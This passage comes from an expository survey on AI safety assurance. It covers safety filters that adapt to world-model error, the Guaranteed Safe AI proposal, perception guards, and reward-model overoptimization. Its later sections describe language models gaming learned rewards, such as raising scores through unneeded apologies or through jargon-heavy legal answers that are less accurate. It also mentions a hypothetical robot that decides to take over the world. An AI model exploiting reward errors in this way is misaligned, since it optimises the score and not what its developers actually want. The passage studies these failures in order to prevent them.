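Another approach is to measure the model's error while the robot is working and make the robot more cautious when the error grows. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) applies this approach to a safety filter, a program that checks each action before the robot takes it and can replace it with a safer one. The filter uses a world model to predict the next state and a trained network to estimate how safe that state is. Both networks work with latent states, lists of numbers that summarize what the cameras show.

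The filter repeats these steps several times a second:

1. It works out the present latent state from the latest images and measures how far this is from the state that the world model predicted.
2. It adds this error to its record and uses the record to set a radius for likely errors.
3. It predicts the next state, then searches within that radius for the state with the lowest safety estimate.
4. If that lowest estimate is at or below a threshold, it replaces the planned action with a safer one.

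Suppose the threshold is 0.15 and the predicted state has a safety estimate of 0.40. If the model has been accurate, the lowest estimate within the search radius might be 0.32, so the robot continues. If the model has been making large errors, the radius is wider and the lowest estimate might be 0.10, so the filter intervenes. The filter starts with the widest radius it allows and narrows it only if the predictions prove accurate.

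The first test used a simulated car with a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. Cao and Bansal compared their filter with three others. LatentSafe doesn't adapt to errors. UNISafe uses several prediction networks and becomes cautious when their predictions differ. ACoFi becomes cautious when its own safety estimates are inconsistent. In the example they describe, these filters let the car crash, while Cao and Bansal's filter steered it away in time. UNISafe's networks were all trained on the same data, which included no slippery zone, so they agreed on the same wrong prediction.

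A simulated robot arm then had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. Under normal conditions, the new filter had the fewest failures and a success rate similar to the others'. When Cao and Bansal disturbed the model by changing its time step or giving it old images, the new filter had the most successes, but UNISafe had fewer failures, often because it stalled without finishing the task. Which of the two is better depends on how much worse it is to knock over the vase than to leave the task unfinished.

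Another test used a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. Under each of three conditions, 20 failed and 20 successful attempts were replayed with each of the four filters, for 480 runs in total. Under normal conditions, all the filters prevented many of the failures. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, the new filter and UNISafe still prevented many, but the other two prevented few. When the images were 10 steps old, or about two-thirds of a second, the best of the older filters prevented only half as many failures as the new one, though the exact ratio is uncertain with 20 failed attempts per condition. The new filter took about 40 milliseconds per step, roughly twice as long as the others but within the 67 milliseconds available.

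Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the model's error exceeds the radius. With the settings for the real arm, there is at least a 75 per cent chance that this happens in no more than 45 per cent of the steps, plus an allowance that shrinks as the run gets longer. The proof assumes that new runs resemble those used to set the radius, which may not be true once the filter starts changing the robot's actions. Even if the assumption holds, the proof doesn't limit how large these errors are or when they occur, so all of them could come in the second when the tomato leaves the pan. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the filter than the proof is, and Cao and Bansal acknowledge that the filter offers no formal guarantee of safety.

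### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes basing trust in powerful AI systems on safety guarantees, which require three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects the world, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, or a limit on the probability of harm, that others can check.

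Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide this. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. They conclude that if a self-driving car completes a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is generous, since a car with exactly that rate would have a 37 per cent chance of a clean record. Tests also assume that later conditions will resemble the test conditions, but other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars. They cite bridge building as a precedent for replacing trial and error with theory. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory has since brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

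A proof about a model doesn't establish anything about reality if the model is wrong in a way that affects the result. The definition given by Dalrymple and colleagues allows for imperfect models in two ways.

The first is conservative over-approximation, where the model includes everything that could happen and some things that couldn't. Suppose a warehouse robot stops within 1.8 to 2.4 metres in tests. The model could allow any stopping distance up to 3 metres, and the verifier could prove that the robot always starts braking at least 3 metres from a person. The developer then doesn't need to know the exact stopping distance, as long as it is no more than 3 metres. Yang and colleagues' robot relies on the same idea.

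The second is to use several world models, each with a probability. Suppose a developer has three models of how people move around the warehouse:

| World model | Probability that it is right | Chance of an injury per year if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| People keep to the walkways | 90% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| People sometimes step off | 9% | 1 in 100,000 |
| People often run across | 1% | 1 in 100 |

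The overall chance of an injury is about 1 in 9,800 per year, and 98 per cent of it comes from the least likely model. Leaving that model out would make the robot look more than 50 times as safe. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on the probability of the worst model, and that probability cannot be proved. It also depends on having thought of the right models, the problem that Kaplan and Garrick's category "other" was meant to cover.

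### Can a sound model also be useful?

The main criticism of the proposal is that a model of the open world can't be both sound and useful. A sound model has to include everything that might happen. For an AI system that talks to millions of people, that includes how they might react, and for one that designs proteins, how the proteins might affect living cells. Some of those possibilities are bad whatever the system does, so the verifier would never approve anything. If the developer removes the far-fetched possibilities, the verifier can approve more, but the model may no longer include what actually happens.

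Andrew Dickson made a related argument in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He does not expect strong guarantees about how AI systems behave in the physical world. At best, he expects guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

Yang and colleagues' robot is a small-scale example of how this can happen. With a limit only 16 per cent too high, its model was still sound but nearly useless, even though the task had just five possible actions.

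One possible reply, among several in the 2024 proposal, is that the definition requires over-approximation only where feasible and otherwise accepts an estimated limit on the probability of harm. This makes the proposal easier to carry out, but much of the criticism still applies, because the estimate is only as reliable as the probabilities used to calculate it.

Another reply is that the model only has to cover effects relevant to the safety specification. The warehouse robot needs a model of floors, brakes and people's walking speeds, but not of the economy. This answers the criticism well for machines with a narrow job in a controlled place. It helps much less with a general-purpose assistant, which could cause harm through almost anything people do with its answers.

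Dalrymple and colleagues point out that testing also depends on strong assumptions. Developers often leave these unstated. An explicit world model at least lets an outsider read the assumptions and object to one, such as a maximum stopping distance of 3 metres on a floor that is sometimes wet. This is an advantage only if people can understand the model. If the world model were itself a large trained network, outsiders would again be unable to read its assumptions.

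The criticism therefore limits where a guarantee would be much use, but it doesn't defeat the proposal in general. People could reasonably decide whether to accept the warehouse robot based on a proof, but nobody has a world model that would justify the same trust in a proof about a general-purpose assistant.

### Limiting trust in learned perception

Even with a perfect world model, the warehouse robot must know the present state of its surroundings before it can predict the next one. If its camera system fails to detect a person, a proof that it always brakes for people it has detected doesn't protect that person.

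Engineers are expected to understand the behaviour of a critical computer system's components almost completely. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby consider this infeasible for trained networks, so they would rely on the networks as little as possible and guard them with simpler systems. A guard on the warehouse robot could be a conventional circuit that cuts the power whenever a laser scanner detects anything within 3 metres. Engineers can fully analyse that circuit even if the planner is unpredictable.

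However, many guards need learned perception themselves. A guard for a self-driving car has to tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag, or the car will keep stopping unnecessarily. For these cases, Bloomfield and Rushby look at ways to reduce the trust placed in each network, such as using several different perception systems, adding further layers of defence, and defining operating conditions narrowly.

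Using several perception systems reduces missed detections only to the extent that their errors are independent. If two detectors each miss 1 person in 1,000 independently, both miss the same person once in a million. But if a tenth of each detector's misses happen in low sun that blinds both, they miss the same person at least once in 10,000, a hundred times as often. UNISafe's networks had this weakness because they made the same wrong prediction for the slippery zone.

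Perception errors can also affect Cao and Bansal's filter, because it measures the world model's error against a state that another trained network estimates from the images. That network takes the world model's own prediction as one of its inputs. If both miss the vase, the measured error can stay small while the arm moves towards the vase. A sensor that doesn't use either network, such as a contact switch on the arm, could detect the vase, though perhaps only after the arm had touched it.

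## Learned reward models with small average error

A robot that plans with a world model also needs a way to score each future it predicts. Developers can write the scoring rule by hand for a simple delivery, but nobody has a formula for a neatly folded towel or a helpful answer. For tasks like these, developers often train a reward model, a network that estimates how good an outcome or answer is.

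For language models, the training data are usually pairs of answers to the same question, labelled to show which one a person preferred. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard formula for the probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2:

P = exp(r_1) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2)),

where r_1 and r_2 are the rewards that the model gives the two answers. If the first reward is 2 points higher, the probability is 88 per cent. Training uses the logarithmic score, which is a proper scoring rule, but only on the pairs in the data.

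Developers then adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A simpler method, best-of-*n* sampling, generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. Both methods favour answers that the reward model overestimates as well as answers that are good. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to apologies, so a language model could raise its reward by apologizing unnecessarily.

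### A rare error that decides every choice

In a hypothetical example, a reward model correctly assigns a value of 1 to every action but one. That action makes up 0.1 per cent of the data and has a true value of −5, but the model assigns it 5. The average error is 0.001 × 10, or 0.01. An optimizer that picks the action with the highest learned value always picks the bad one, so it gets −5 instead of 1, a loss of 6.

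Ordinary tests would reveal little wrong with this reward model. It ranks 99.8 per cent of random pairs correctly, counting ties. Its average squared error is only 0.1, even though squaring gives large errors more weight. Someone who checks 1,000 random actions has a 37 per cent chance of missing the bad one.

The loss depends on how hard the optimizer searches. The table shows what happens when it draws *n* actions from the data and keeps the one with the highest learned value.

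| Actions drawn | Chance of picking the bad action | Average learned value | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.04 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.38 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 3.53 | −2.79 |

Here optimization can only do harm, because all the other actions are equally good. In practice it usually helps at first. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured this with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges and smaller reward models trained on its preferences. As the language model was optimized against a smaller model, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-*n* sampling, the curve was

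gold score = d × (α − β × d),

where α and β depend on the reward model, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting one, using the same formula as the planner-based score for car detectors. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5 and is back where it started at d = 5. Larger reward models and more training data reduce the problem, according to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023).

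### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Average error can also make a harmless reward model look bad. If every learned reward is exactly 100 times the true one, the errors are large but the best policy is the same. Conversely, two reward functions with values close to zero can differ very little and still rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, give both cases as reasons not to compare reward functions by their raw values.

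Another harmless difference is potential shaping, which adds a bonus of γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from state s to state s′. Φ can be any fixed score for states, and γ is the discount factor. If Φ is higher near a robot's charger, the robot gets a bonus for approaching the charger and a penalty for leaving. Over a whole route, these cancel except for a term that depends on the starting point, which the robot can't change.

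Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC that removes these differences before comparing two reward functions. It has three steps:

1. Replace each reward R(s, a, s′), for taking action a in state s and reaching s′, with R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. E is an average over randomly drawn states S and S′ and actions A. Any potential shaping cancels out.
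2. Draw a sample of transitions and calculate the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards. This ignores differences of scale.
3. Take √((1 − ρ) / 2) as the distance. It is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

In the invented example, EPIC gives the maximum distance of 1, because the learned and true rewards are constant except on the bad action, where they move in opposite directions. If half of the other actions are instead worth 0 and half are worth 2, and the reward model values them all correctly, the distance falls to 0.16. But the optimizer still picks the bad action, and now loses 7.

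EPIC also depends on which transitions are in the sample. Gleave and colleagues tested it in a simulated maze with a reward called Mirage, which they designed to defeat it. Mirage matches the true reward except near one spot behind a wall, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. The table shows each reward's EPIC distance from the true one, using transitions from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. The last column is the average true return of policies trained on each reward, where closer to zero is better.

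| Reward used for training | Random | Expert | Mixture | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On random or expert transitions, Mirage looks closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards do, yet it produces the worst policy in the table. Neither the random policy nor the expert visits the spot behind the wall often enough to reveal the error. A mixture of the two does, because the expert gets the robot around the wall and the random actions then take it off the direct route.

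The guarantee that Gleave and colleagues proved for EPIC accounts for this. If D is the distance, the regret of the policy that is best for the learned reward is at most

16 × K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ).

‖R‖ measures the overall size of the true rewards. K is the coverage factor, meaning that neither the truly best policy nor the chosen one makes any transition more than K times as often as that transition appears in the sample. For Mirage and random transitions, K is very large, so even a small D guarantees little.

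Skalse and colleagues' distances, called STARC, also remove differences that average out by chance. A reward of 1 for an action is equivalent to a coin flip between 0 and 2. Recognizing this requires at least a sample of what each action leads to. If the learned reward rates one policy at least as highly as another, the true loss from choosing it is at most

U × (best true value − worst true value) × STARC distance,

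where U is a constant for the given environment. Skalse and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret.

EPIC has neither property. Its bound depends on ‖R‖, which can be very large even when the best and worst policies differ only slightly. It can also assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies in the same order.

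In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for the most comparable version of STARC. STARC is harder to estimate in larger environments. In a simulated robot arm, the estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for an equivalent reward, which should have had a distance of 0, and 1.71 for the opposite reward. The estimates ranked the two rewards correctly, but a developer would struggle to use them to choose a maximum acceptable distance.

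Both distances require a true reward to compare with. Benchmark designers often have one, but developers modeling human preferences need a trusted substitute. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that EPIC can also require rewards for transitions that never happen in the real environment, and that a learned reward model may be inaccurate on those transitions.

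### When low error guarantees low regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2024), Fluri and colleagues proved that for any given data distribution that covers every possibility, a low enough average error in the reward model guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error above zero, there are data distributions for which a reward model with that error can lead to high regret.

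Suppose the agent makes only one choice, every action makes up at least a share *d* of the data, and the average error is ε. The errors on the best action and the chosen action add up to at most ε/*d*, and the regret can't exceed that sum. In the invented example, the limit is 0.01/0.001, or 10, and the actual regret is 6. To guarantee a regret of at most 1, the average error would have to be 0.001 or less. If the rarest action made up one millionth of the data, the average error would have to be one millionth or less. Most of the answers a language model could give are far rarer than that, so no realistic test error would be low enough to guarantee this.

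Developers usually try to limit the damage with a penalty for straying from a reference policy, typically the language model before this training. The optimizer then maximizes

average learned reward − β × KL divergence.

The best policy under this rule multiplies the reference probability of each action by exp(learned reward / β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the invented example, with the data as the reference policy and β = 1, the chance of the bad action rises from 0.1 to 5.2 per cent, and the average true value is 0.69. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.5, the chance is 75 per cent and the average is −3.5.

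A penalty of β = 1 therefore prevents most of the loss from this reward model, but not from every model with a small average error. Suppose the bad action makes up only one millionth of the data and has a learned value of 14.8. The average error is about 0.00002, or 500 times smaller, yet the policy picks the bad action half the time. Fluri and colleagues proved that the general problem remains even with penalties. A stronger penalty would help here, but you can't tell from the average error how strong it has to be, and a very strong penalty also prevents useful changes to the policy.

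### Heavy-tailed errors

The most extreme errors largely determine whether a KL penalty works. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split the learned reward into true value plus error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of a value above *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high learned reward with almost no KL divergence and no real improvement in true value.

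Suppose that a reward model has a 1/*t*³ chance of overestimating an answer by more than *t* points, and that these errors are independent of the answer's quality. A policy can raise the share of such answers in its output to 1/*t*.

| Overestimate of more than | Share before | Share after | Rise in average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 1.3 | 0.37 |
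| 1,000 points | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1.5 | 0.013 |
| 1,000,000 points | 1 in a billion billion | 1 in a million | 1.5 | 0.00003 |

The average reward rises by about 1.5 points although the answers get no better, and the KL penalty shrinks towards zero. If the errors were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would require a KL divergence of at least 1.125.

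The result is much better for light-tailed errors that are independent of true value. If true value is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that it grows without limit as the penalty is relaxed. But independence is a strong condition. Suppose true quality follows a bell curve, and only answers within one standard deviation of the average have errors, which are twice as widely spread as quality itself. The very highest scores then come almost entirely from ordinary answers with large errors. However strict the selection, average quality levels off at one standard deviation above the mean. (Kwa and colleagues put this limit at 0, but their own assumptions give 1.)

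Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and both looked light-tailed. On 16,000 texts from the language model Llama 7B-chat, the rewards from Starling 7B-alpha, one of the two, roughly followed a bell curve. A search for high-scoring text also found no way to raise its average reward much at a small KL divergence. If the language model produced the best text from the search 1 per cent of the time, the average reward would rise by less than 0.03 points, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Testing two models with one search method can't rule out heavier tails elsewhere. Since light-tailed reward models can still lead to overoptimization, Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are not independent in practice.

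Capping the reward removes the heavy tail, but it can introduce a different error. For example, a trading program with a capped reward receives the same penalty for a ruinous loss as for a large one.

### Does accuracy predict the trained model's behaviour?

Developers usually judge reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs they rank correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether accuracy predicts how much a language model improves. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with several reward models and used a separate high-quality reward model as the true reward. The table shows how four measures correlated with the gain in true reward after one pass through the training questions.

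| Measure of the reward model | Correlation with the gain |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the language model's own answers | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on answers from a standard collection | −0.51 |
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Average of variance and both kinds of accuracy | 0.94 |

Reward variance measures how widely the rewards differ among answers the language model is likely to give. A reward model that gives good answers 1.001 and bad ones 1.000 ranks them perfectly but provides almost no signal to learn from. The negative correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was deliberately built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful. Accuracy also mattered more later in training, when the true reward levelled off and could fall if the reward model was inaccurate.

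The best reward model also varied from one language model to another. Malik and colleagues found something similar with their benchmark, in which reward models pick the best of four answers. Benchmark scores correlated strongly with results from best-of-*n* sampling. In reinforcement learning, however, performance could drop significantly if the reward model and the language model came from different families, so the top-scoring reward model wasn't always the best choice.

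*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports a negative correlation between reward models' accuracy on this benchmark and how much the language models trained with them improved. Accuracy on questions like those used in training predicted improvement better. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy, and reward models of similar accuracy produced policies that performed differently. Accuracy therefore seems to be a poor way to choose between reward models unless developers measure it on the questions and answers that will come up in training.

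Even when a reward model's average error is small, training against it changes the outputs it scores. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a visual reward model for robots whose evaluation hid errors in the cases that optimization made more common.

In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's proxy reward rose during training while its accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. It went from right to wrong on 141 questions and from wrong to right on 4. Its answers became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy had already fallen from 50 to 33 per cent between steps 15 and 45 of 476. The logged KL divergence was still only about 0.007 at that point, so a low reading did not show that the model was still safe to optimize.

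### When an approximate reward is enough

Approximate rewards can work well when the data cover what the policy does. In Gleave and colleagues' maze, the reward learned from preferences produced policies almost as good as those trained on the true reward. When the researchers moved the wall, the learned reward produced slightly better policies than the true reward did, with a return of −5.0 against −6.6.

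Limiting optimization also limits the average error. If a policy takes no action more than K times as often as that action appears in the data, its average error is at most K times the average error on the data. Best-of-*n* sampling can make an answer at most *n* times as common, so K is *n*. In the invented example, the average error on the data is 0.01, so the limit with 10 draws is 10 × 0.01 = 0.1, and the learned value is about 0.1 too high. With 1,000 draws the limit is 10, which is too loose to be useful.

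To apply this, a developer has to measure the average error on answers from the same language model that will generate the *n* candidates. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, so developers commonly stop after a few passes through the data. They can also update the reward model as the language model changes, as in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the amount of preference data and the distance a policy may move as separate budgets, and examines how much movement the data can support.

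These limits apply to average error, so they may be enough for a writing assistant whose occasional bad answer does little harm, but not where a single failure would be catastrophic. *Risks from Approximate Value Learning* describes a hypothetical towel-folding robot that has learned human values almost perfectly, but has a 1 in 100 million chance each second of deciding to take over the world. It would probably pass a year of safety tests, yet its expected time to failure is about three years. With 1,000 such robots, the first failure would come after about 28 hours on average.

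One commenter replied that some approximation is unavoidable because people disagree about cases such as a badly written digit that could be a 5 or a 6. That is a good reason not to demand perfect agreement with human judgement, but people don't disagree in the same way about whether a towel-folding robot should take over the world. As with the forbidden glucose readings, a developer can set a maximum rate for that kind of error and test for it. Testing ten robots for a year instead of one reduces the chance of seeing no failures from about 73 per cent to about 4 per cent, if the fault is as likely to appear during the test as afterwards.
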